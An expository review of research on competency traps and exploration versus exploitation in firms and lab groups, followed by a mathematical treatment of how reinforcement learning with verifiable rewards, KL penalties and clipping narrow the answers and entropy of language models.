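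*Hot Stove Effect*, an online summary of the research, cites two sets of findings about real people that are consistent with the model. In experiments by Erev and colleagues, people took fewer risks as they gained experience, which the model predicts because the chance of having had at least one bad result keeps rising. The summary also cites Dittmar and Duchin, who found that executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later invested less and held less debt. However, those executives may simply have learned something true about debt.

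*Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, by Biele, Erev and Ert, reports contrary evidence from two experiments in which the payoffs shifted over time. The typical participant did not become risk averse, and participants were more likely to take the risky option just after losing with it than just after a safe choice. The hot stove effect requires people to avoid an option after a loss, but many of these participants kept choosing it.

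### Slower learning and its price

If the problem comes from repeating successes too readily, it should be smaller in a learner that reacts less sharply to outcomes. Denrell and March find that slower, less precise or more forgetful adaptation makes a learner more willing to take up risky and new activities, but also makes it stay longer with bad options.

*Cautious Exploitation*, a simulation paper in the journal *Organization Science*, measures this trade-off. It separates the error of persisting with an inferior option, which it associates with competency traps, from the error of dropping a good one after mixed results, as in the hot stove effect. The simulated organization chooses among 100 options over 100 periods. Each option has its own fixed probability of success, which the organization initially believes to be 0.5. After a success, its belief about the option moves some fraction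 of the way toward 1, and after a failure it moves the same fraction of the way toward 0.

The best combination was the slowest learning the simulation covered, a fraction of one tenth, together with always choosing the option that currently looks best. This organization earned about 21% less than it would have by using the best option throughout. It tried only seven or eight options and got stuck on inferior ones more often than other organizations, but once it was using an option from the top tenth, it almost never left. An organization that learned equally slowly but had a strong tendency to explore tried about 60 options and found nearly the best one, but it then stayed with a top option less than 5% of the time and fell 44% short. Organizations that learned very fast fell about 32% short however much they explored.

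These results seem to contradict earlier simulations, including Posen and Levinthal's, in which some deliberate exploration was best. The results differ because the organizations form their beliefs differently. In Posen and Levinthal's model, the organization averages its whole record, which makes its beliefs slow to change, and it needs deliberate exploration to compensate. When beliefs keep responding to new results, a run of failures is enough to make the organization search.

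But slow learning might not protect a method that needs practice. In this simulation, an untried option that fails the first time drops from 0.5 to 0.45. The organization then turns to one of the many options still at 0.5 and never comes back. Slow learning therefore helps only options that have some early successes. Each option's odds of success are also fixed, so the organization can get stuck on an inferior option but can't become skilled at it.

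### A learner with foresight

The quick office compares only current yields, but a learner with foresight can also fall into the trap. Denrell and Le Mens (2020), in *Revisiting the Competency Trap*, model such a learner, which follows an optimal strategy for balancing exploration and exploitation. It still comes to prefer options that start well and decline with practice over options that start badly and improve, even though the two have the same expected value.

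A two-year example shows how this can happen. Each year a manager chooses between a standard method, which yields 5, and a new method of unknown type. The manager knows how common each type is but not which type the new method is.

| Type of new method | Share | Yield on first use | Yield on second use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40% | 8 | 8 |
| Poor | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| Fader | 10% | 8 | 2 |
| Late bloomer | 10% | 2 | 8 |

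The manager should try the new method in the first year, because its expected yield is also 5 and the result helps the manager choose a method for the second year. If it yields 8, it is probably a good method, with an expected yield of 6.8 next year, so the manager should keep it. If it yields 2, there is only a one-in-five chance that it is a late bloomer, so its expected yield next year is 3.2 and the manager should go back to the standard method. This plan earns 10.9 on average over the two years, and no other plan earns more.

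After the first year, a manager with a fader expects it to average 7.4 over two uses, and a manager with a late bloomer expects 2.6. Both methods average 5, so each estimate is off by 2.4. In the second year, the first manager uses the fader again, sees it yield 2 and corrects the estimate. The second manager has stopped using the late bloomer, so never learns that 2.6 is too low. Both managers considered the future and read the evidence correctly. Most methods that start badly stay bad, so dropping one is usually the right choice.

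Denrell and Le Mens infer that many selection systems, even optimally designed ones, will be biased against late bloomers, so this bias does not prove that a system is short-sighted. One example would be a company that decides which trainees to keep based on their first-year results.

Their result concerns options of equal value, but in a competency trap the neglected method is better, so foresight can still help. Suppose the manager has ten years instead of two, and a late bloomer yields 8 in every year after the first. Trying a disappointing method for a second year lowers that year's expected yield by 1.8. But it also gives a one-in-five chance of finding a method that yields 3 more than the standard one in each of the remaining eight years, an average gain of 4.8. A manager who looks ahead would therefore try again, while one who looks only at next year would not. Foresight prevents the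 traps in which the eventual gain outweighs the yield lost to more practice. Others remain because testing every unpromising method to the end would lose more yield than it gained.

### Three kinds of myopia

In *The Myopia of Learning*, Levinthal and March (1993) had given short-sightedness a larger role and a broader meaning than a failure to plan. They argued that learning from experience leads organizations to overlook distant times, distant places and failures.

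In the long run, the practice loop leaves an organization less and less able to do anything but its usual work. Levinthal and March give the example of Ford, which drove down the cost of the Model T for years and then had to shut its factory for a considerable time to change over to the Model A. Improvement at one level can also hide a problem at another, so that an organization refines a method instead of replacing it. When a defence manufacturer's sales staff respond to a shrinking military budget by finding buyers abroad, they have adapted well, but its directors then feel less pressure to ask whether it should still be making weapons.

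Myopia about distant places means neglecting effects outside the learner's own neighbourhood. A firm that explores bears the cost and the risk, while other firms can copy whatever works. Each firm's best strategy may be to let the others go first, but if they all do that, there is nothing to copy. Even a firm with perfect foresight would have this incentive, so the problem comes from the industry as a whole rather than from an error by any one learner.

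Skilled people seldom fail at what they usually do, so organizations overlook failures and overestimate their chances at other things. Organizations also promote people with good records, some of whom were lucky, so their senior managers expect more success than they will have. People also misjudge the odds of rare events they have never experienced. Engineers who have never seen a nuclear accident become too confident that they can prevent one, while scientists become too doubtful that they will make a major discovery if they have never made one.

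Overconfidence works against the hot stove effect. A manager who underrates risk may try something new that a more accurate manager would refuse. Levinthal and March accept this as one way organizations keep exploring, although they expect most overconfident managers to fail.

### The failure trap

An organization can also explore too much. In what Levinthal and March call the failure trap, an organization replaces a disappointing new method with another, which also disappoints, and so on. They give three reasons: most new ideas are bad, even good ones tend to do poorly until people have practised them, and organizations lower their aspirations more slowly than they raise them, so their targets stay too high.

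The office example shows how good ideas can fail this way. Suppose the office has an endless supply of new methods, all as good as the one in the first table, and a target of 55 per job. It tries each method for five jobs, during which the yield rises from 30 to about 44, and then drops the method for missing the target. With eleven jobs of practice, any of these methods would have passed 55 and gone on toward 90. Instead, the office never gets beyond about 44, and would have done better with the old method.

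The failure trap and the competency trap therefore share a cause, a lack of practice with methods that need it. Levinthal and March suggest that an organization can escape the failure trap by finding an exceptionally good alternative or by quickly lowering its aspirations. With a target of 40, the office would have kept the first new method it tried. To escape a competency trap, they suggest, an organization has to instead raise its aspirations quickly or receive false feedback that exaggerates the value of exploring. The quick office, content with 58, would start looking again if its target were 70.

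Choosing between these cures is difficult because, after five poor jobs with a new method, the office can't easily tell whether the method is bad or the office is just new to it. With a lower target, the office would also keep some methods that never become good.

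## Evidence from firms and from groups in the laboratory

Researchers cannot rerun a firm's history with a method it dropped, so in field studies they look for indirect signs of a trap, such as long experience or past success followed by worse results. In laboratory experiments, they can randomly assign people to different conditions, but only for short tasks.

### When experience and success do harm

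Thousands of retail banks operated in Illinois between 1900 and 1993, and their history is consistent with a competency trap. Recent experience of competition made a bank less likely to fail, but experience in its distant past made it more likely to fail. One plausible reason is that banks learn to compete under current conditions and keep the same habits when conditions change.

Research on old firms often suffers from survivor bias, because the firms that did badly have disappeared and the survivors look better than a typical firm did. Here the bias should work against the finding, since only banks that survived early competition can have distant experience of it. But failure records don't show which better methods, if any, the old banks neglected.

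Mergers show more closely how past success can mislead managers. Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, analysed 167 acquisitions by 29 American banks between 1986 and 1995. In a 1996 survey, a senior manager at each bank rated its acquisitions on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". For each acquisition, Zollo calculated the share of the bank's earlier acquisitions that the manager considered successful. He compared that share with the bank's stock return over the three years after the acquisition, relative to companies of similar size and valuation.

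The more successful managers had rated a bank's earlier acquisitions, the worse its stock did after the next one, and this relationship was stronger in banks that had made more acquisitions. Managers' ratings of an acquisition were also barely correlated (0.06) with the stock's performance after it.

Zollo calls this a confidence trap, in which confidence grows faster than competence, whereas in a competency trap the skill is real. One of Zollo's examples is Banc One, which had extensive experience converting the computer systems of banks it bought. In Colorado, it used its usual routines on a bank that was already moving to another new system. Trying to do both conversions at once led to a long period of instability.

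Zollo considers two other explanations for the negative relationship. One is regression to the mean, but that could only make past success a poor predictor of future success, not a predictor of failure. The other is that banks with troubled acquisitions look harder for improvements. Zollo replies that the relationship became more negative with experience, which suggests growing overconfidence. But experienced banks might also be better at fixing the problems they find, so this doesn't rule out the second explanation.

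The timing of the survey is a more serious weakness. Managers rated the early acquisitions after they knew how the later ones had gone. If a recent one had disappointed them, the earlier ones may have looked better by comparison, which would produce the same pattern without any overconfidence. The survey also missed banks that had themselves been taken over, including 16 acquired while it was being organized, and these may have included some of the worst acquirers.

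Other research on acquisitions, which Zollo reviews, has produced mixed results on whether experience helps. Kusewitt (1985) found that companies that made acquisitions faster did worse, while some later work found a benefit from experience. Haleblian and Finkelstein (1999) found that performance fell with experience and then rose. Hayward (2002) found that acquirers did better after small losses on earlier deals than after gains, which fits the idea that success discourages search.

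Success does not always make firms cautious. In the American computer industry, firms that had survived a history of competition were especially likely to change direction, even though doing so was especially dangerous for them.

### How much exploration pays

March's argument that firms need to balance exploration and exploitation is hard to test, because neither appears in a company's accounts. Uotila, Maula and colleagues (2009), in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Financial Performance*, measured the balance by counting words in 258,513 Reuters news items about 279 large American manufacturers from 1989 to 2004. They took the words from March's definitions, such as "search" and "discovery" for exploration and "refinement" and "efficiency" for exploitation. A firm whose coverage in one year contained 30 exploration words and 70 exploitation words would score 0.3.

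This measure is crude. The researchers had to exclude "Internet Explorer" and "PlayStation" from the word counts, and in a check on 14 companies, the counts had a correlation of 0.52 with human readers' judgments.

Uotila and colleagues then related the scores to each firm's market value divided by the book value of its assets. This ratio rose with the share of exploration up to a point and then fell. Most firms explored less than would have been best for their value. Exploration benefited firms more in research-intensive industries. The curve is similar when exploration is measured by patents in technologies new to the firm, and most firms again explore too little to reach the peak.

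Causation could run the other way, because a rising firm can afford to explore more and journalists may describe it as innovative. Uotila and colleagues used the firms' own earlier figures to reduce this problem, which works only if those figures have no separate effect on current value. They also chose their sample from the Standard & Poor's 500 index of 1989, so a firm didn't have to survive until 2004 to be included. But every firm was already large in 1989, so the sample leaves out firms that explored and failed while they were small. This may make exploration look safer than it is.

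Some management practices are designed to favour exploitation. Process management means documenting a firm's procedures, following them consistently and improving them in small steps. ISO 9000, an international quality programme, certifies firms for doing this. In a 2002 paper described by Knowledge at Wharton, Benner and Tushman examined 20 years of patents in the photography and paint industries. Firms that did more process management produced more patents that built on their existing knowledge, both in number and as a share of their total.

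The share of a firm's patents that build on existing knowledge can rise without the firm exploring less. If a firm goes from ten patents that build on existing knowledge and ten that don't to thirty that do and ten that don't, the share rises from 50% to 75%, but the firm explores as much as before.

Benner's follow-up, *Dynamic or static capabilities?*, covers the decade in which photography moved from silver-halide film to digital technology. Firms that used process management more responded less strongly to this shift with new products. Of these field studies, this one comes closest to showing a competency trap, because film manufacturers were skilled in a technology that a better one was replacing. However, firms that intended to stay with film also had the most reason to perfect their procedures, so their process management may have resulted from that choice rather than caused it.

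Zollo found that written procedures weakened the link between perceived past success and worse results. He counted the tools each bank had developed for acquisitions, such as checklists, integration manuals and staffing models. In banks with many more tools than average (one standard deviation above the mean), perceived past success no longer predicted worse results. Experience with a mix of profitable and unprofitable targets also weakened the link.

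These findings are compatible with Benner and Tushman's, because a manual that improves performance on one task can also start the practice loop and so harm performance on other tasks.

### Whether well-connected groups settle too early

In the simulations with subgroups, organizations found better solutions when ideas spread slowly. Mason and Watts tested this with people in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), running 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 worked on a complex problem. Groups whose networks let information pass more quickly did better, even on a type of problem that researchers had expected to favour slower networks.

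Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found the opposite with 180 data scientists. Participants chose which variables to include in a statistical model. One problem had 14 variables, giving 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could add or remove one variable, or copy another member's model.

Each of the eight trials had two groups working on the same problem from the same starting models. In one group, each member was connected to everyone else and saw the group's four best models. In the other, members formed a ring, and each saw only the models of the four nearest people. The restriction was mild, since in a ring of ten nobody was more than three steps from anyone else.

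The ring found a better model than the fully connected group in all eight trials. If the network made no difference, one type of group would win all eight trials less than 1% of the time. The ring also found the best possible model in four trials, and the fully connected group never did. After the first round, the fully connected groups were ahead because 64% of their members had copied the best model available. Members of both types of group chose to explore equally often, but in the fully connected groups, many were exploring from the same model. The rings found 36% more solutions than the fully connected groups.

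The rules of this experiment closely followed those of the simulations. When a change made a model worse, the program restored the previous version, so nobody could build on a worse model to reach a better one. The leader board also showed everyone in a fully connected group the same few models to copy.

How people copy may explain why the two experiments disagree. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated groups in which each member looked at three contacts. Slow networks did better when members copied the contact with the best result, and fast networks did better when members copied the most common solution. Copying the most common solution slows the spread of new ones, because several people must hold a solution before others adopt it, so even a fast network keeps some variety. Participants in Mason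 and Watts's experiments were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that at least two of their three contacts shared, which fits this explanation. But Barkoczi and Galesic don't know exactly which rule those participants followed.

Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, still describe the research as contradictory and offer another explanation. In their simulation, slow networks did better when members mostly copied each other's solutions, while fast networks did better when members mostly used their different skills to point out new options to each other.

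In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, by Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), participants guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. Group members tended to settle on similar solutions even when there was an equally valid alternative. Networks with local cliques did better on problems that called for broad exploration, while networks with more long-range links did better on problems that didn't.

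### Taking breaks from each other

A group can also slow the spread of ideas by communicating less often. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, asked groups of three to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Each person had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds. Members of some groups could see each other's latest routes in every round after the first (constant contact), others only in every third round starting with the fourth (intermittent contact), and others never (no contact).

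In some trials, participants could also reload their own best route so far with one click. The table gives the results of 514 trials. A round counts as "close" if a participant had 22 or 23 of the 25 legs right and nobody in the group had yet found the shortest route.

| Contact | Different routes tried | Close rounds | Close rounds followed by improvement | Groups finding the shortest route | The same, with reloading |
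|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 21.4 | 18.5% | 2.9% | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| Intermittent | 27.5 | 10.6% | 8.9% | 48.3% | 39.3% |
| None | 30.5 | 8.0% | 7.1% | 44.1% | 38.1% |

(All columns but the last are for trials without reloading.)

Groups in constant contact were close to the shortest route more often than the other groups, but they seldom improved from there. Groups with intermittent contact found the shortest route significantly more often than groups in constant contact. They also found it more often than groups with no contact, though that difference could be due to chance, and their average route was better than that of groups with no contact. Even the person with the best route in a group improved more after seeing the others' worse routes, because time apart had made those routes different enough to contain useful parts.

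Like constant contact, reloading improved the average route but reduced the number of different routes tried, by 20% to 29%, and the advantage of intermittent contact disappeared. So a person's own past success can narrow their search even when there is nobody else to copy. Still, this isn't a competency trap, because a saved route doesn't get shorter with practice.

Bernstein and colleagues expect no such benefit from breaks on simple problems that need little exploration, or on problems so irregular that part of one good solution doesn't help in another. Random assignment rules out survivor bias and reverse causation in this experiment, but a trial lasted at most about 14 minutes, whereas a firm may use a method for years and its staff's jobs may depend on keeping it.

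### Separate units for exploration

Firms sometimes try to protect exploration by giving it to a separate unit with its own procedures. In a later paper, Benner and Tushman argue that firms should shield exploratory work from process management within an "ambidextrous organization", one that both explores and exploits. Their patent research gives a reason to try this but doesn't show that separation works.

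He and Wong tested a related idea in *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2004), with a sample of 206 manufacturing firms. Their results were consistent with the view that firms benefit from combining exploration and exploitation. A firm could combine them in separate units or with the same staff, so the study is not evidence for separation. The success of intermittent contact in the laboratory suggests that any separate unit should also share its results regularly, but the laboratory groups were three people working on a map, and the finding may not apply to a research division.

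Of the organizational claims, premature agreement has the best support. Brackbill and Centola produced it in randomized experiments, although Mason and Watts's results show that it is far from universal. Correlations suggest that success and refinement narrow what firms do, but they have other possible explanations. The practice loop has the least direct support. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would let people choose repeatedly between two methods that both improve with practice, then make those who had dropped the better one practise it to see whether they surpassed their earlier results.

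## The mathematics of reinforcement: why a favoured answer gains on its equals

The rule that updates a language model is a formula, unlike the habits of a firm, and it can be solved exactly in simple cases. The simplest case is a prompt with two correct answers that each earn a reward of 1.

RLVR's objective doesn't determine how often the model should give each correct answer. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that every policy that is always right maximises the objective, whether it repeats one answer or divides its probability evenly among all the correct ones. Which of these policies training produces therefore depends on the update rule, the starting probabilities and chance.

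### The log-ratio equation

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) treats each possible answer as one option with its own logit, a score that the model converts into a probability. The softmax function gives the probability of answer i as p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ_j e^z(j), where z(i) is the answer's logit. Training uses gradient ascent, which moves each logit in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise the average reward.

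1. Dividing p(i) by p(j) cancels the sum, so ln(p(i) ÷ p(j)) = z(i) − z(j). The log-ratio of two answers changes only if their logits move by different amounts.
2. A small increase in z(i) makes answer i more likely and all the others less likely. It raises the average reward at a rate of p(i) × a(i), where the advantage a(i) is the reward for answer i minus the current average reward.
3. Each logit therefore moves at the rate p(i) × a(i), and the log-ratio of i and j changes at the rate p(i) × a(i) − p(j) × a(j).

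Two equally good answers, i and j, have the same advantage, a. If the model gives them with probabilities p(i) and p(j), then log(p(i)/p(j)) changes at the rate a × (p(i) − p(j)). As long as the model sometimes fails, correct answers have a positive advantage, so the more common of two correct answers gains on the other. The rate depends on the probabilities because training reinforces an answer only when the model samples it, and the model samples the more common answer more often.

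Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time and another 10% of the time, and fails the other 60%. The average reward is 0.4, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.6. The common answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the rare one's at 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

Two quantities stay constant from then on. The logit rates add up to zero, so the sum of the logits doesn't change. The two correct answers' logits rise in proportion to p(1) and p(2), which keeps e^(−z(2)) − e^(−z(1)) constant. These two constants determine the ratio of p(1) to p(2) at every level of accuracy. The last column of the table gives the result of a different update rule, the natural gradient.

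| Accuracy | Common / rare answer, ordinary gradient | Ratio | Common / rare answer, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 30% / 10% | 3 | 30% / 10% |
| 90% | 80% / 10% | 8 | 67.5% / 22.5% |
| 99% | 95% / 4% | 24 | 74% / 25% |
| 99.9% | 98.6% / 1.3% | 74 | 75% / 25% |

With the ordinary gradient, accuracy rises from 40% to 90% and the common answer ends up with all of the gain. After that, the rare answer also becomes less likely in absolute terms. GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales every logit's update by the same factor, so it changes the speed of learning but not these ratios.

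### Whether collapse is unavoidable

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable as long as the objective is average reward, whatever the optimization algorithm. They propose changing the objective by dividing each answer's reward by the answer's frequency. Their equation is correct for the case they analyse, but their conclusion about collapse is too strong.

The argument that the log-ratio grows linearly, and the ratio therefore exponentially, requires a constant advantage. With right-or-wrong rewards, the advantage of a correct answer equals the failure rate, which shrinks as the model improves. In the example, the ratio triples between 90% and 99% accuracy and triples again between 99% and 99.9%, but the second tripling takes about nine times as long. A training run of ordinary length can easily end with the model still using both answers.

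The result also depends on what counts as one option. Suppose the common answer has three wordings and the rare answer has one, and each wording has its own logit and a probability of 10%. All four wordings then receive identical updates, so the ratio between the two answers stays at 3:1, even though the objective, the starting probabilities and the ordinary gradient are the same as before.

A language model falls between these cases, because different wordings of an answer depend on many of the same parameters. Sinha and colleagues' grid experiment has a similar structure. A simulated agent could reach one endpoint by 35 routes and another by 7, for the same reward. Under GRPO, the agent ended up at the first endpoint almost every time, even with an entropy bonus. If each route had its own logit, the ratio between the endpoints would have stayed at 5:1, at least without sampling noise. But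 routes to the same endpoint share many of their moves, so reinforcing one route also makes similar routes more likely.

Changing the update rule can also remove the effect. A natural gradient step limits how far the probabilities move, whereas an ordinary step limits how far the logits move. Cui and colleagues show that an answer's logit then changes in proportion to its advantage, without the factor p(i). In the example, the logits of both correct answers rise at 0.6, so their probabilities stay at a ratio of 3:1. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the same result and identifies the rule as the replicator equation. Biologists use this equation to describe how types spread through a population according to their fitness, with equally fit types keeping their relative numbers.

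Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, assume an update of this kind and find that GRPO preserves the ratios among correct answers. They do find a winner-takes-all collapse in STaR, a method that trains a model on its own correct answers. They disagree with Sinha and colleagues about GRPO because the two analyses assume different update rules. Neither rule describes real training exactly, because developers usually use AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter, on a network whose answers all share parameters. Cui and colleagues note that the natural gradient takes too much computation for most language models, but that common training methods limit each update in a loosely similar way.

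An earlier forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also attributes mode collapse to the update rule. It proposes an alternative that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement, so updates stop once the network predicts the rewards correctly.

### When the favoured method is worse

The factor p(i) can also favour a worse method over a better one. Suppose method A is right 80% of the time and method B is always right. The model uses A for 40% of its answers and B for 5%, and fails on the rest. The average reward is 0.37, which A exceeds by 0.43 and B by 0.63. A's logit still rises faster, at 0.40 × 0.43 = 0.172 compared with 0.05 × 0.63 = 0.032 for B, because the model uses A more often.

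According to Sinha and colleagues, the initial values of p × a determine which outcome wins, which would be A in this case. But *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* proves that ordinary gradient ascent with exact averages eventually concentrates on the outcomes with the highest reward. As A takes over, the average reward approaches 0.8, so A's advantage disappears while B's stays near 0.2. B's share falls to just under 3% before it begins to recover.

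Real training uses samples instead of exact averages, so B might disappear before then. At its lowest point, B appears in only about one in five groups of eight rollouts. The natural gradient avoids this danger on average, because it makes B gain on A from the start at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards, however rare B is.

This comes close to a competency trap, but neither method gets better with practice here. The calculation covers only the choice between methods.

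### Chance and the loss of an answer

Even when the update rule treats equally good answers the same on average, sampling noise makes their probabilities diverge. In the worked example, a group of eight rollouts has a 43% chance of missing the 10% answer. If that group contains the 30% answer, the update reinforces only that answer.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this noise to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The typical fluctuation is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so sampling four times as many rollouts halves it. In the standard model of drift between equally fit types, the chance that a type eventually takes over equals its initial share. If two correct answers started at 3:1, the common one would therefore be the sole survivor in three out of four runs on average, and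 the rare one in the rest. The average share across many runs would still be 3:1, even though each run would end with only one answer.

In a small simulation by Lochab and colleagues with three correct outputs, GRPO amplified whichever correct output happened to appear more often in the early samples, and the policy collapsed onto it. This happened even when all outputs started out equally likely.

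In GRPO, this drift can stop before an answer disappears. When the model is 99.9% accurate on a prompt, more than 99% of groups of eight rollouts are all correct and produce no update. The mix of answers then barely changes, except through side effects of training on other prompts.

An answer that has become very rare is unlikely to come back. A softmax policy never gives it a probability of zero, but on-policy training can reinforce it only after sampling it. Lochab and colleagues put the threshold for this rarity at a probability of roughly one divided by the number of rollouts. If an answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and training draws 320 rollouts for its prompt over the whole run, the chance that it appears is about 3%. Even if it appears, it gets no reinforcement when the other rollouts in its group are also correct. The rare answer is more likely to recover if the usual answer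 starts to fail, or if training on other prompts strengthens the method that the rare answer uses.

### What a KL penalty changes

The idea that maximizing reward destroys variety is older than RLVR. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that plain reward maximization "unavoidably leads to distribution collapse", in which the model always produces the same text. That follows if a single text has the highest reward, but if several texts tie, any mixture of them maximizes expected reward.

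A KL penalty changes the objective to the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model, where β is the penalty's coefficient. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve this total. The quantity r − β × ln(p ÷ p_ref) must therefore be the same for every answer, where r is the answer's reward and p_ref is its probability under the reference model. Solving for p gives:

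best probability of an answer ∝ p_ref × e^(r ÷ β)

Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian inference. The reference model supplies the prior belief and the reward supplies the evidence.

Two correct answers with equal rewards have the same exponential factor, so at the optimum they keep their ratio from the reference model. In the worked example, the two answers end up at 75% and 25% under a weak penalty. But a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e^2, or 7.4, when β = 0.05, and by e^100, or about 10^43, when β = 0.001, the coefficient DeepSeek used. This effect matters most in RLHF, where rewards vary by degree.

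GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that loss of diversity is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. If rewards differ slightly and the KL penalty is weak, the optimal policy puts almost all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. If rewards are equal, it never raises the probability of a rare answer relative to that of a common one, whatever the penalty's weight, β.

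In one example, a common answer has a reference probability of about 1.7% and a reward of 0.75, while a rarer one has about 0.26% and a reward of 1. The two are equally likely at the optimum when the penalty weight β is about 0.13. A stronger penalty can preserve variety, but it also preserves the preference for the worse answer, which is four times as likely as the better one at β = 0.5. A weaker penalty favours the better answer, which is over twenty times as likely as the worse one at β = 0.05.

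"Mode collapse" is a misleading name for what happens when rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if all high-reward answers have a high probability. If the reference model already gives a correct answer a low probability, neither it nor the tuned policy meets this definition. But the penalty hasn't made the imbalance worse, and the less likely answer's probability may still rise, for example from 10% to 25%.

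In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove that, under a KL penalty, each correct answer gains probability in proportion to its probability in the base model. They call this reinforcement bias. The same distinction between absolute and relative gains applies here. In the worked example, the common answer gains 45 percentage points and the rare one 15, but both grow by a factor of 2.5, so their ratio doesn't change.

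Their second effect, selection bias, does more damage. In their model, training identifies correct answers from a sample of the base model's output and gives a reward of zero to any answer missing from that sample. A sample of eight includes the 30% answer 94% of the time but the 10% answer only 57% of the time. A correct answer that the sample misses gets the same reward as a wrong one, and if the penalty is weak, it loses almost all its probability. Real training draws a new sample at every step, so a missed answer can still be rewarded later if it stays common enough to appear.

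*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimal policy gives some probability to every answer the reference model can produce. But that probability may be too small to matter, since an answer 10^43 times less likely than its rival will in practice never appear in a sample.

The optimum is also a poor guide to how long training takes to reach it. At 99% accuracy in the worked example, with β = 0.001, ordinary gradient ascent pushes the two correct answers apart more than forty times as strongly as the penalty pulls them back. The pull becomes stronger only when the model almost never fails. If developers keep replacing the reference with the latest model, as DeepSeek did, the penalty pulls the answers toward whatever ratio the model had reached at the last replacement.

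### Why entropy usually falls

The equations so far treat an answer as a single choice. The same reasoning applies to each token and gives a rule for when an update makes the model more or less certain. Cui and colleagues derive this rule from two facts.

- A small increase in a token's logit changes the entropy H at that position by −p × (ln p + H) per unit. Since H is the average of −ln p, the bracket is positive for a token with an above-average log-probability and negative for one below the average.
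- Adding up the effects of all the logit changes gives minus the covariance between ln p and the change in logit. The covariance is positive if the tokens whose logits rise tend to be the likelier ones.

An answer's logit changes in proportion to its probability p times its advantage with the ordinary gradient, and in proportion to its advantage alone with the natural gradient. The result has the same pattern in both cases.

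| | Likely token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Reinforcing a token makes the model more certain if the token's probability is above e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the model's token distribution, and less certain if it is below. If a model gives one token 90% and another 10%, H is 0.33 and the threshold is 72%, so reinforcing the first token increases certainty and reinforcing the second reduces it. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximate formula for single tokens that changes sign at the same point.

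Entropy therefore falls when the model's confident choices tend to be the ones that earn rewards. Cui and colleagues expect this early in training, because a base model's confidence is often justified, and their measurements during training fit the rule. On a problem where the model is confidently wrong, reinforcement should raise entropy at first. The worked example behaves this way if the whole answer is treated as a single choice. Failure is the most likely outcome at the start, so entropy over the three outcomes rises as failure becomes less common. By the time accuracy reaches 90%, entropy is falling.

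A fall in entropy is therefore partly a by-product of success. The derivation is a first-order approximation for small steps, and it assumes each token has its own logit at every position. It predicts only token entropy, not the number of solution modes.

### How clipping shifts entropy

Training programs often make several updates from one batch of rollouts. GRPO clips these updates to keep the model from moving too far from the version that produced the batch. With the usual limits of 0.2, a token in an above-average answer gets no further reinforcement once its probability exceeds 1.2 times what it was when the model sampled it, and a token in a below-average answer gets no further suppression once its probability falls below 0.8 times the original.

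These limits affect common and rare tokens differently. The upper limit doesn't restrain a token at 90%, which would have to reach 108% to hit it, whereas a token at 1% hits it at 1.2%. The upper limit therefore mainly restricts rewarded rare tokens, and reinforcing those tokens would raise entropy. *DAPO* raises the limit to 1.28 for this reason, a change known as clip-higher.

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) prove that when one token has nearly all the probability, the lower clipping limit preserves entropy and the upper one reduces it. Suppose an update raises that token from 99% to 99.3%. The other tokens fall from 1% to 0.7% in total, which takes them below the lower limit, and clipping then prevents further suppression. If an update instead lowers the dominant token, the others rise past the upper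 limit, and clipping prevents further reinforcement.

The condition about a dominant token usually holds. Park and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Before training, one token had at least 99% of the probability at 63% of positions, and after 360 steps this was true at 86% of positions.

Park and colleagues trained models with random rewards to separate the effect of clipping from that of learning. Random rewards carry no information about which tokens are good, so without clipping they should leave entropy roughly unchanged on average. With both clipping limits at 0.2, entropy fell in models from three families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo. It stayed roughly constant in a freshly initialized network, which has no dominant tokens.

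The proof covers only simplified updates, so the paper also tests a real network with the AdamW optimizer. It copies a model after its first update and gives each copy the same second update under a different clipping rule. The lower clipping limit raised entropy by about 0.0006, and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015.

Removing the upper limit also helped a 7-billion-parameter model solve more problems when it had many attempts at each. Over three runs with genuine rewards, its pass@32 on four mathematics tests averaged 58.5%, compared with 53.5% under the usual limits. Its average accuracy per attempt hardly changed (38.2% against 38.0%).

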